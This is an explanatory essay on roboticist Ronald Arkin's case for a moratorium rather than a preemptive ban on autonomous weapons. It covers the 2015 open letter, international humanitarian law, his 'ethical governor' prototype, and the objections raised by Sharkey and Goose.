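# Ronald Arkin's case against a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons

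## What did the 2015 open letter ask for, and where did Arkin stand?

Ronald Arkin is an American roboticist, now professor emeritus at Georgia Tech, who has argued since the 2000s that armed robots might one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Arkin thought a ban was premature and preferred a moratorium, at least until people had agreed on what they were regulating and had found out whether such weapons could spare civilians.

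### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), while campaigners and newspapers prefer "killer robots". In his July 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin used "autonomous" in the roboticist's sense, which, unlike the philosopher's, doesn't require free will or moral agency. A machine is autonomous in this sense if it can designate and engage a target without further human help after someone has given it its task.

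By that definition, some autonomous weapons are decades old. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy mounts on ships to stop incoming missiles, can search for a target, track it, shoot at it and assess whether it was destroyed, all on its own. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives into the radar. People decide when and where to switch these weapons on, and engineers fix in advance what kind of object they attack, but the machine picks the particular target.

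International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in war and includes the Geneva Conventions. It binds both sides, regardless of who started the fighting. Its rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objects but never on civilians. The rule also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. This is one reason Arkin usually writes of "noncombatants", meaning people whom nobody may attack, where others write of civilians.

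Proportionality is the IHL rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. The rule provides no formula for judging this. A strike likely to kill a given number of bystanders might be lawful against a headquarters but unlawful against a single truck. Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, argued in Communications of the ACM in December 2015 that this rule would be especially hard for machines to apply, because a slight change in the facts can change whether an attack is proportionate.

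The Martens clause, a looser provision, subjects cases that no treaty has foreseen to "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Goose thought fully autonomous weapons would probably fail that test. Arkin granted in his 2013 essay that someone could make that case, but said IHL lawyers had not yet agreed on what the clause means.

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, and Goose called it the best example of a preemptive ban, a treaty that prohibits a kind of weapon before armies widely deploy it. The CCW's members agreed in November 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and held expert meetings in May 2014 and April 2015. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.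 Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that this happened again in November 2026, when Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and the conference settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

### The letter of 28 July 2015

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, helped organise the letter and hosted it online. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. The official date is 28 July, though the text was public the day before. Of the signatories, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk drew most of the press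 attention. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and more than a dozen current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations probably mattered more within the field.

The number of signatories depends on the date and on who is counted. Common Dreams (2015) reported more than 1,000 on 27 July. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) gave over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others on 29 July. *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (Walsh, 2015) reported more than 2,700 researchers by 14 August. An undated tally from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, listed 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. The coalition's update to *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) gave 3,037 researchers on 15 January 2016. The institute's own page gives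 an undated total of 34,378 signatures. It is therefore accurate to say that thousands of AI researchers signed, but not that 20,000 did, because about six in seven signatories in the tally of 20,171 came from outside the field.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", and gave the example of an armed quadcopter that can search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions for them.

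That line is less clear than it looks. Arkin (2014), in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a set of slides for a defence-industry conference, listed cruise missiles alongside Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence missile as examples of lethal autonomy already on the battlefield. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, thought the whole concept was vague. In *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he concluded that the killer cyborg in the 1984 film *The Terminator* is not autonomous by the letter's definition, because a defence network called Skynet has already chosen its victim. If Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon, a ban on the whole class comes too late to be preemptive, and Arkin had written in 2013 that "the horse is out of the barn".

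The signatories wanted a ban mainly to prevent a global AI arms race. They mentioned the familiar argument that robots reduce their owner's casualties but make it easier to go to war, then set it aside. If any major military power pushed ahead, they wrote, others would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market and, through it, terrorists, dictators and warlords, for whom a cheap machine that can pick out members of one ethnic group would be ideal. The signatories expected deployment to be feasible "within years, not decades".

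The signatories also worried about their profession. Most chemists and biologists do not want to build chemical or biological weapons, and have supported the treaties against them. According to the letter, AI researchers feel the same about AI weapons and fear a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of their work.

These are all predictions, and the letter contains little to support them apart from the comparison with nuclear weapons. It also contains almost nothing about the safety of civilians, which was Arkin's main concern. The casualties discussed in its second paragraph are those of the weapon's owner. Only one sentence concerns civilians, and it states that AI can make battlefields safer for them in many ways "without creating new tools for killing people". Arkin claimed that some of the new tools for killing might themselves make civilians safer, and the signatories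 did not address that claim.

In the letter's last line, the signatories called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Both qualifiers narrow the request, but the signatories defined neither. "Offensive" would seem to exclude a ship-defence gun such as Phalanx from the ban, and "meaningful human control" is a disputed standard for how much say a person must have over each use of force. Goose wanted a broader treaty that would prohibit the development, production and use of all fully autonomous weapons, offensive or otherwise, and require meaningful human control over every decision to target and kill. Arkin also endorsed meaningful human control, so agreement on the standard was unlikely to settle much between the two sides. In his half of Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he described it as "something everyone wants" and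 proposed to secure it by giving humans an override while the weapon is running.

### A roboticist with Army money

Arkin joined Georgia Tech in 1987 and later directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory. He based his designs on animal behaviour, studying frogs, insects, dogs, birds and wolves for ways to make robots act sensibly in places their builders had not mapped. The military paid for much of this work. His 2014 slides open with a list of past defence funders, including the Army, the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He also worked on civilian projects, including companion robots for Sony and Samsung and the care of people with Parkinson's disease.

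Arkin's research on ethics in armed robots began in 2006 with a grant from the Army Research Office. His curriculum vitae, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, lists the grant as $290,437 over three years, much less than the $1.7 million he later received from another defence agency for work on predicting how reliably robots would perform. He acknowledged the Army's support on the first page of the 2013 essay.

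Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described the project's two aims. He and a graduate student, Lilia Moshkina, first surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public online. Of the respondents, 56 per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, both in open warfare and in covert operations, and 66 per cent wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The sample was not representative. The typical respondent was a well-educated man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, which if anything makes the resistance more striking.

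The second aim was an artificial "conscience", software that would keep a robot's actions within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. Arkin's group built a prototype and tested it in simulation. He published a book on the work, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, in May 2009. Four years later he still called the results "baby-steps" and said they were not something an army could field.

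### From the 2013 essay to the 2015 exchange

Arkin had been making his case in public for years before the letter appeared. The main dates are these:

- **July 2013:** *AISB Quarterly*, the magazine of a British AI society, publishes his essay on noncombatants, three months after the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.
- **13 May 2014:** Arkin debates Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who helped to found the Campaign, on the opening day of the CCW's first expert meeting in Geneva. Siegel (2014), in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN*, reported it the next day.
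- **January 2015:** He takes part in a debate on autonomous weapons at a large AI conference in Austin, Texas, where Goose (2015), in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, also speaks for a ban.
- **30 June 2015:** Arkin and Russell sit on the same panel at a Washington think tank. The subject is whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity, as Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, noted.
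- **28 July 2015:** Russell and Walsh announce the open letter.
- **5 August 2015:** Arkin's answer appears in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. The date comes from Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015).
- **December 2015:** Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main association of computer scientists, prints Goose for a ban and Arkin against.

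Arkin's August article in IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, replied to the letter only loosely. Most of it repeats the 2013 essay nearly word for word, and it does not mention the arms race, the letter's central issue. His openness to a ban also appears in the 2013 essay, so it was not a concession to the letter's 20,000 signatories.

In 2015, Arkin argued that research on armed autonomous robots should continue, because such machines might eventually follow IHL better than soldiers do and so save noncombatants. In the meantime, he preferred a moratorium, followed by regulation of how armies use the weapons, to a preemptive ban. He was "not averse to a ban" and would accept one if the humanitarian goal proved unachievable.

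People have often described Arkin as a champion of killer robots. On the day of the Geneva debate, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution called him their "global front man" in an article that also quoted his reply: "I abhor warfare." In December 2015 he wrote that he was "not Pro Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems", or in favour of any lethal weapons, and hoped that nobody would ever need to use them. The U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot* quotes him telling an audience that "we should not create robot armies even if it were possible", since someone on the battlefield has to understand how horrible war is.

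The label had some basis. One of Arkin's 2014 slides is titled "Lethal Autonomy is Inevitable", and he had written that a ban looked unenforceable and that using the robots might become a moral imperative if they saved enough lives. But the label fitted others in the debate better. Arkin never asked anyone to welcome the weapons, as Galliott (2015) did in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, which called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" two days after it was announced.

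## Why did Arkin think armed robots could spare civilians?

Arkin's argument has four premises, which he repeated with little change between 2009 and 2017:

1. War will continue, whatever anyone would prefer.
2. Soldiers regularly break IHL, and neither laws nor training have stopped them.
3. A robot need not be perfect. It need only obey IHL better than soldiers do.
4. If a robot can do that, it will save noncombatants, and using it may be a moral duty.

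Arkin's argument assumes that war will continue, which few people would dispute, and depends on how badly soldiers behave and whether a robot could do better. In December 2015 he wrote that human conduct in war had set an "unfortunate low bar". His 2013 essay had set a higher one, that the robot should outperform soldiers "without mission performance erosion". This condition excludes a robot that breaks no laws only because it never fires, which no army would want.

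### The evidence against soldiers

Arkin's main evidence is a US Army survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). He copied twelve of its findings into *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). It was the first such Army survey to include Marines and to examine ethical behaviour, according to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). Between late August and early October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq filled in anonymous questionnaires. *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*, by Cooper, Newton and Yarvis, reports that the units' own mental health staff handed out the questionnaires, which may have made some respondents more guarded.

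About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, which here meant needlessly hitting or kicking someone or needlessly damaging property. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels. On several questions the Marines gave more worrying answers than the soldiers:

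| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a unit member for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

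An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* gave a more favorable interpretation, saying that troops who had such thoughts "did not act on them". That is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreatment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

The survey supports Arkin's claim that misconduct was common, but nobody can calculate from it how many lives a better-behaved robot would save. It records attitudes and the conduct that people were willing to admit. Someone who would not report a killing has not necessarily seen or committed one. None of the twelve findings counts civilian deaths or separates those caused by misconduct from those caused by error or by attacks that IHL permits. A robot that obeyed every rule would prevent the deaths from misconduct and might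 reduce errors, but it would still carry out the lawful attacks. The benefit therefore depends on how many deaths had each cause, and Arkin did not have those figures.

Arkin also listed reasons why people kill civilians in war, which he took from a book by Hugo Slim. Some, such as revenge and recklessness, are failings of individual soldiers that a robot might lack. Others, such as genocide, the punishment of a population and the killing of people who might later become fighters, are often policies. Arkin called all these ways of thinking "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts", but a government that wanted to kill civilians would also give the robot its orders.

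### Six claimed advantages

Arkin's later papers give nearly the same reasons as *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (2009) for why robots might do better than human soldiers. The most persuasive is that a robot has no need to protect itself. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether someone approaching is armed may shoot to stay alive. A robot can hold its fire, move closer and risk destruction, because an army can replace it.

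Arkin also expected robots to sense more than soldiers can, using radar that penetrates walls and detectors for sound and ground vibration. They could combine this information with reports from other sources far faster than a person, which would help when soldiers must decide within seconds with only partial information.

Robots would also lack the anger and fear that drive some soldiers to commit crimes, and the survey's findings on anger lend this point some support. But emotions restrain people too. Arkin's 2010 paper cites a wartime study in which only 15 per cent of American infantrymen had fired at the enemy. Historians have since disputed that figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, a robot would lack that reluctance as well. Arkin accepted that some people would consider a battlefield robot's lack of compassion a serious deficit. He answered that the laws of war already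 contain much of what compassion demands, so a robot that obeyed them would in effect show compassion.

Arkin also thought that a robot working beside soldiers could watch them and report any crimes they committed. This could help because the survey found that soldiers were reluctant to report such crimes themselves. Arkin acknowledged, however, that soldiers might not accept a robot in this role.

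Most of these advantages do not require a robot to choose its own targets. The operator of a remotely piloted machine is out of danger, better sensors and faster data processing can help a human decide, and an unarmed camera can record a crime. Arkin welcomed research on "ethical advisory systems for human warfighters". The case for autonomy is stronger where the operator's own anger is the problem, or where there is no time to ask an operator. Arkin pointed out that abuses also happen with drones that a human directly controls.

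### The USS Vincennes

The last advantage Arkin claims for robots is that they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe and ignore what contradicts it. His example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The cruiser's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but men in the control room reported a military aircraft descending towards them, and the captain fired. Navy investigators concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played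 a major part.

This example supports Arkin's case better than the survey does. The mistake killed many people, which is far worse than a kick or a broken window, and software that read the altitude directly would not have reported a climb as a descent. But the correct readings did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so a person or a machine still had to decide what a climbing aircraft with a civilian code was doing near a sea battle.

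Modern AI can also misinterpret unfamiliar conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, describes "brittleness", a rapid loss of performance when a model meets conditions outside its training data. For instance, a targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. Such a model can make mistakes even though it does not panic, and its operators may have trouble finding the cause.

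### Precision weapons and bounded morality

Arkin thought Human Rights Watch was being inconsistent. He said it had treated the use of precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative, then called for a ban on autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether they would protect civilians better. In December 2015 he suggested that autonomous weapons might in effect be "mobile precision-guided munitions" that could also decide when not to fire.

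An army has a strong reason to prefer a weapon that reliably kills fewer civilians than another for the same military result. But guidance helps a bomb hit the target a person has chosen, even if that person chose the wrong building, while an autonomous weapon also chooses the target. Even a weapon that made better choices could kill more civilians overall if armies used it more often.

Arkin relied on "bounded morality" to make the choice of target manageable. Under this idea, a machine has to meet moral standards only within the narrow mission it was designed for. His examples of such missions were clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in the Korean demilitarised zone. He wanted the robots to work alongside soldiers in high-intensity wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians, and not in counterinsurgencies.

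Arkin would have kept his robots out of counterinsurgencies like the one in Iraq, where the surveyed troops were fighting. This restriction makes the engineering easier but weakens the humanitarian case, because robots that encounter fewer civilians can save fewer of them. Room clearing also fits poorly on his list of missions, since families may be in the rooms.

### How the ethical governor works

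The core of Arkin's prototype is the ethical governor, which sits between the robot's control system and its weapons. It takes its name from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a safe speed. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The control system proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
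3. It checks that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that the attack is militarily necessary, that someone has assumed responsibility and that the target's identity is sufficiently certain. If the identity is in doubt, the robot may manoeuvre for a better look.
4. It applies the forbidding rules, which come from IHL and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
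5. It looks for an obligating rule, an instruction in the rules of engagement that requires the attack. Without one, the robot does not fire, even if nothing forbids it.
6. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every option would do too much harm for the target's importance, the robot does not fire.

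The governor therefore withholds fire by default. In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone, and the control system proposes an attack. The soldiers are in a cemetery, which counts as protected cultural property, so the attack would violate a prohibition. The governor blocks it and reports the reason to the human commander. Arkin's group based the scenario loosely on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, when American forces held their fire on a large group of Taliban at a funeral. The software therefore matched human restraint in this case but did not improve on it.

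A separate component, the "ethical adaptor", deals with attacks that go wrong. After each strike, it compares the damage with the governor's forecast and adds to a variable called "guilt", though Arkin and colleagues state that the robot feels nothing. As the total rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first. At a set maximum, it disables all weapons until someone reviews the mission or an operator overrides the restriction.

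In their worked example, a robotic helicopter bombs an enemy unit, expecting no harm to civilians, but kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. Each death adds 1 point, the unexpected casualties add 50 and the unexpected damage adds 25. A factor of 0.75 reflects the mission's middling importance:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

That is enough to disable the guided bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles, causes more unexpected deaths and reaches the maximum of 100, which disables all its weapons.

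Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are arbitrary placeholders, but any real system would need some numbers. Under the current values, a civilian death that the governor had expected and allowed adds at most one point of guilt, while a single casualty on the robot's own side immediately raises guilt to the maximum. In Arkin's design, guilt can only rise during a mission unless an operator intervenes. A HuffPost critic who called ethical programming "a rhetorical device" wrongly described the guilt value as fading with time.

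Arkin's "baby-steps" were all in simulation. In the cemetery test, the drone has already identified the soldiers as enemies before the governor runs. The experiment therefore shows that software can follow coded rules when it has the right facts, but not that a robot could get those facts on a battlefield. Arkin and colleagues described accurate identification as "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

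### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's replies

Sharkey, Arkin's opponent in the Geneva debate, had already criticized this gap in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He called the governor a "back-end system" that depended entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. He went too far in saying that it had no inference engine, since the prototype contained a simple logic interpreter, though the interpreter could only work with the statements it received.

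Sharkey argued that robots lacked the sensors, the definition and the common sense needed to tell civilians from fighters. A camera might detect a human being but reveal little else about them. Programmers could not simply code the legal definition of a civilian, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Even a robot with perfect vision would need to understand the situation. The Harpy, for example, can recognise an enemy radar but cannot tell whether it stands on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argues that a soldier has to understand a person's intentions to distinguish a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter.

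Arkin argued in part that a robot can risk being shot while it waits for clearer evidence of hostility. He also argued that "bounded morality", which means using robots only in narrow, specified situations, would keep them away from the hardest cases. These arguments work well for a guarded perimeter that civilians have no reason to approach. They are weaker in a town, where an armed man may be guarding his shop and waiting may not reveal his intentions.

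Sharkey also doubted that robots could recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering. In such cases, the governor withholds fire and asks friendly forces to take the person prisoner. But the robot must first detect the surrender, and in 2013 Arkin listed this among the "profound technological challenges" still to be resolved.

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least incidental harm, and the US military already had software for it. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Software might reduce the deaths from a strike near a school from two hundred children to fifty, but someone must still decide whether the target justifies killing fifty.

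For the prototype, the governor's designers rated each target's importance from one to five and decided in advance how much civilian harm each rating would justify. In one simulation, the software found a way to bomb a convoy that spared a hospital and a crowded apartment building but might kill the people in a nearby taxi. It allowed the attack because that harm fell within the limit for the target. A human had judged how much harm was acceptable, as Sharkey wanted, but had done so before anyone knew about the taxi.

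### Does doubting the robot mean doubting AI?

In December 2015 Arkin wrote that if his fellow AI researchers collectively declared that a machine could never surpass human morality, even in narrow battlefield situations, he would conclude that "our community asserts artificial intelligence in general is unattainable".

Arkin has a point if "artificial intelligence" means a machine that can do everything a person can, since such a machine could do a soldier's job at least as well as a soldier, and perhaps without the anger. But many researchers use the term for software that does particular tasks well, and they can believe in such software without believing that it will judge surrender or proportionality. Arkin also argued against a stronger claim than Sharkey had made. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable", but he conceded that an unforeseen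 breakthrough could change his mind. He objected that nobody should rely on such a breakthrough when civilian lives were at stake.

Sharkey was too pessimistic about the pace of progress. In 2012 he thought that robots might acquire limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years. Drones with AI targeting were being used in combat little more than a decade later. That makes Arkin's optimism about the technology look more reasonable, but a drone that can find a target can't necessarily judge whether attacking it is lawful.

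### What armies have fielded since

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list more than a dozen AI-enabled military systems that were in use by 2024. They include Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that reportedly has autonomous targeting and that Russian forces have used widely in Ukraine; Ukraine's Saker Scout drone; Turkey's Kargu loitering munition; and Lavender, an Israeli system that supports targeting decisions but does not itself fire. The list covers who made each system, what it is for and whether it is in use, but not how many civilians it has harmed or spared.

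Such figures alone would not meet Arkin's test, which requires a weapon to harm fewer noncombatants than human troops on comparable missions while doing the military job equally well. The evidence that Simmons-Edler and colleagues assembled does not show that any fielded system meets this test. Their warnings also do not prove that fielded systems fail it, since several of the failures they describe are hypothetical.

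In his chapter of *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a collection from the UN's disarmament office, Arkin reviewed research on ethical software for robots and judged that its use in battle was "likely a decade or two away". By that estimate, the software would arrive between 2027 and 2037, years after armies had begun to use AI targeting without it.

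## Why did he want a moratorium instead of a ban?

In December 2015, Arkin supported a moratorium on "the development and deployment" of autonomous weapons. It would have lasted at least until people agreed on definitions and determined whether the weapons could bring humanitarian benefits. If the weapons could, armies would introduce them gradually, under rules that limited them to narrow missions in wars between states, alongside soldiers and subject to a human override. Arkin would accept a ban if the weapons could not bring such benefits.

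Arkin's wording in Communications of the ACM leaves the second condition unclear. In one sentence, the moratorium runs until people know whether robots can reduce noncombatant casualties, even if the answer is no. In another, he supports it "until that goal can be achieved". Read strictly, that phrase would keep the moratorium in place for as long as robots fell short, which would amount to a ban if they never succeeded. He named no body to judge the evidence and set no deadline, although a joint proposal he signed in 2019 did have a time limit.

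### How his wording changed

In his 2013 essay, Arkin backed a call for a moratorium from Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. According to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), Heyns recommended in April 2013 that governments declare national moratoriums and that a panel of specialists in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and philosophy propose an international framework within a year. Heyns warned that if states waited too long, the matter would "quite literally, be taken out of human hands". His moratorium covered testing and production as well as use.

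Arkin described the moratorium's purpose more narrowly, as ensuring that the technology "meets international standards before being considered for deployment", which would let laboratories keep working on it. In a December 2015 article he proposed suspending development as well, but he also called for "a robust research agenda" and asked that nobody end such efforts prematurely.

Perhaps he meant that universities could go on with simulations and prototypes while nobody built weapons for an army. But simulations cannot show whether a robot would treat civilians better than soldiers do. His own tests of the ethical governor gave the software facts that a real robot would have had to discover. Finding out would require building a robot with working sensors and testing it in realistic conditions, which most people would call development. Taken literally, then, the 2015 moratorium would stop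 the work needed to end it. The 2013 version avoids this problem because it would bar only deployment, but armies could still build and stockpile the weapons, so it would do little about the arms race that worried the open letter's signatories.

His terms for accepting a ban also shifted. In 2013 he did not oppose removing the weapons from the battlefield "if international society so deems it fit". By 2015 his acceptance depended on the humanitarian project failing. In 2017, in Communications of the ACM's *Potential and Peril*, he suggested deciding weapon by weapon which were viable and which to ban. He also said that armies should not field weapons that "can't do as well as human fighters", a slightly lower standard than requiring them to do better.

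The 2013 essay also described a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, as "tantamount to a quasi-moratorium". The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the description was generous, because those officials can approve a weapon without waiting for an international definition or for evidence that it would spare civilians.

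### His objections to a ban

Arkin's main complaint was that a ban would cut off research before anyone knew what it could achieve. Goose, who argued for a ban in the same issue, denied that it would curtail basic AI research. His essay, which Human Rights Watch (2015) also published, proposes prohibiting only work on technology that is useful solely for fully autonomous weapons or explicitly intended for them. That should reassure most of the researchers who signed the letter, but not Arkin, because he designed the ethical governor for armed autonomous robots. The ban would probably cover it unless he turned it into an adviser for human soldiers.

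He also thought that existing law might be enough. In 2013 he argued that IHL already forbids these weapons until they can demonstrate adequate distinction and proportionality, and that states should change the law only once someone had shown it to be inadequate. Two years later he attributed this view to others, writing that "some contend" it. But if IHL already forbids the use of unfit weapons, a moratorium would add little. He could have answered that each government judges its own weapons, and that a moratorium would stop it from approving them too early.

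Arkin also thought a ban would be "unenforceable even if enacted" and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. Autonomy is especially hard to police because much of it is software, and an inspector looking at a drone may not be able to tell whether it will wait for an operator's approval. But a moratorium on the same weapons would need the same inspections. Governments might sign a moratorium more readily, since they would be giving up less, but Arkin doubted even this. In 2013 he wrote that he had urged ban advocates to ask for a moratorium instead, but admitted that one was "hard to envision occurring".

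A moratorium might be harder to enforce than a ban. Goose expected a ban to work largely through stigma, which he said had led governments that hadn't joined earlier weapons treaties to respect their main provisions. Arkin wanted to avoid "stigmatization of the weapon systems". A government that broke a moratorium would be using a weapon that everyone had agreed might turn out to be acceptable.

Arkin's remaining objection was that the campaign rested on fear, "pathos and hype", much of it from Hollywood. Goose did appeal to the "visceral negative reaction" he had met in many audiences, but he offered it as evidence under the Martens clause, which gives public conscience some legal weight. His arguments about arms races and accountability do not depend on fear inspired by films.

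### Would a ban cover Arkin's robots?

The letter's signatories wanted to ban offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". If an override counts as meaningful control, the ban would allow the robots that Arkin hoped to build.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots sorted robotic weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the robot attacks only on command. With a human on the loop, it picks targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Arkin's robots would have a human on the loop. They would be autonomous under his 2013 definition, which requires only that a machine need no further help once tasked, but not under his 2017 definition, which requires that there be no opportunity for human intervention.

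Ban advocates defined the weapons differently. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) describes them as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control "over individual attacks". An operator who supervises twenty robots and could in principle stop any of them does not obviously control each attack. Blanchard and Goussac note that when Human Rights Watch first called for a treaty in 2012, it also included robots under only limited human supervision.

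An override is useful only if someone has time to use it. Arkin argued that battle was becoming too fast for soldiers to make sound decisions, and he counted speed among a robot's advantages. An operator in such a fight will also struggle to judge whether to stop the robot. An override can also endanger civilians. In Arkin's prototype, an operator could use one to give weapons back to a robot that had lost them for causing too much harm.

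### Goose's case and Arkin's answers

Goose's central moral claim was that a machine should not decide who lives and dies, however well it does so. He said that delegating the decision crosses "a fundamental moral and ethical line" and removes compassion as a check on killing. Arkin did not answer this directly in December 2015. He argued from results, saying that soldiers kill civilians, that the status quo is "utterly and wholly unacceptable", and that technology might improve it. He had come closer to answering in 2013, when he observed that if war is an inherently human endeavour, then so are atrocities. No evidence gathered during a moratorium, even of lower casualties, would settle the question for someone who believes the line is absolute.

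Vardi, whose editorial introduced the exchange, doubted that the line exists. He wrote that Goose's argument assumes humans now make every life-and-death decision in battle, whereas a lethal action in a modern war results from many decisions, some made by people and some by machines. This is a fair description of modern war, but a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side, such as a soldier who picks a target and fires, and one who releases a swarm over a town and leaves it unattended.

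Vardi's doubt may weaken the case for a moratorium more than the case for a ban. Arkin wanted the suspension to last until people agreed on definitions, so it would have to begin before they had agreed on what to suspend. Vardi also doubted that Arkin's humanitarian aims would be met, writing that weapons designers work mainly to make weapons more lethal and that protecting noncombatants would be "a minor goal at best".

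Goose expected it to be hard to hold anyone responsible for a robot's crime, whether the operator, the superior officer, the programmer or the manufacturer. Arkin had argued in 2013 that robots have no moral agency, so a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. His prototype therefore refused to fire unless someone had accepted responsibility beforehand. But that acceptance doesn't establish that a court could convict the person of a war crime if the robot did something he or she neither intended nor had reason to expect.

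Arkin's answers were weakest on proliferation. Goose shared the open letter's fears about an arms race and the black market. He also made an argument that the letter's signatories had set aside, that leaders will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. In 2013 Arkin listed proliferation and the lower threshold for war among the counterarguments, said he had good answers and referred readers to his other writings. The December article does not answer either objection. Arkin's limits on use would bind only armies willing to observe them, and Goose doubted that even those armies would keep to them. He thought countries that had accepted the weapons for certain places or purposes would be tempted to use them elsewhere "during the heat of battle". A government losing a counterinsurgency would have an obvious reason to bring in robots that Arkin had reserved for wars between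 states.

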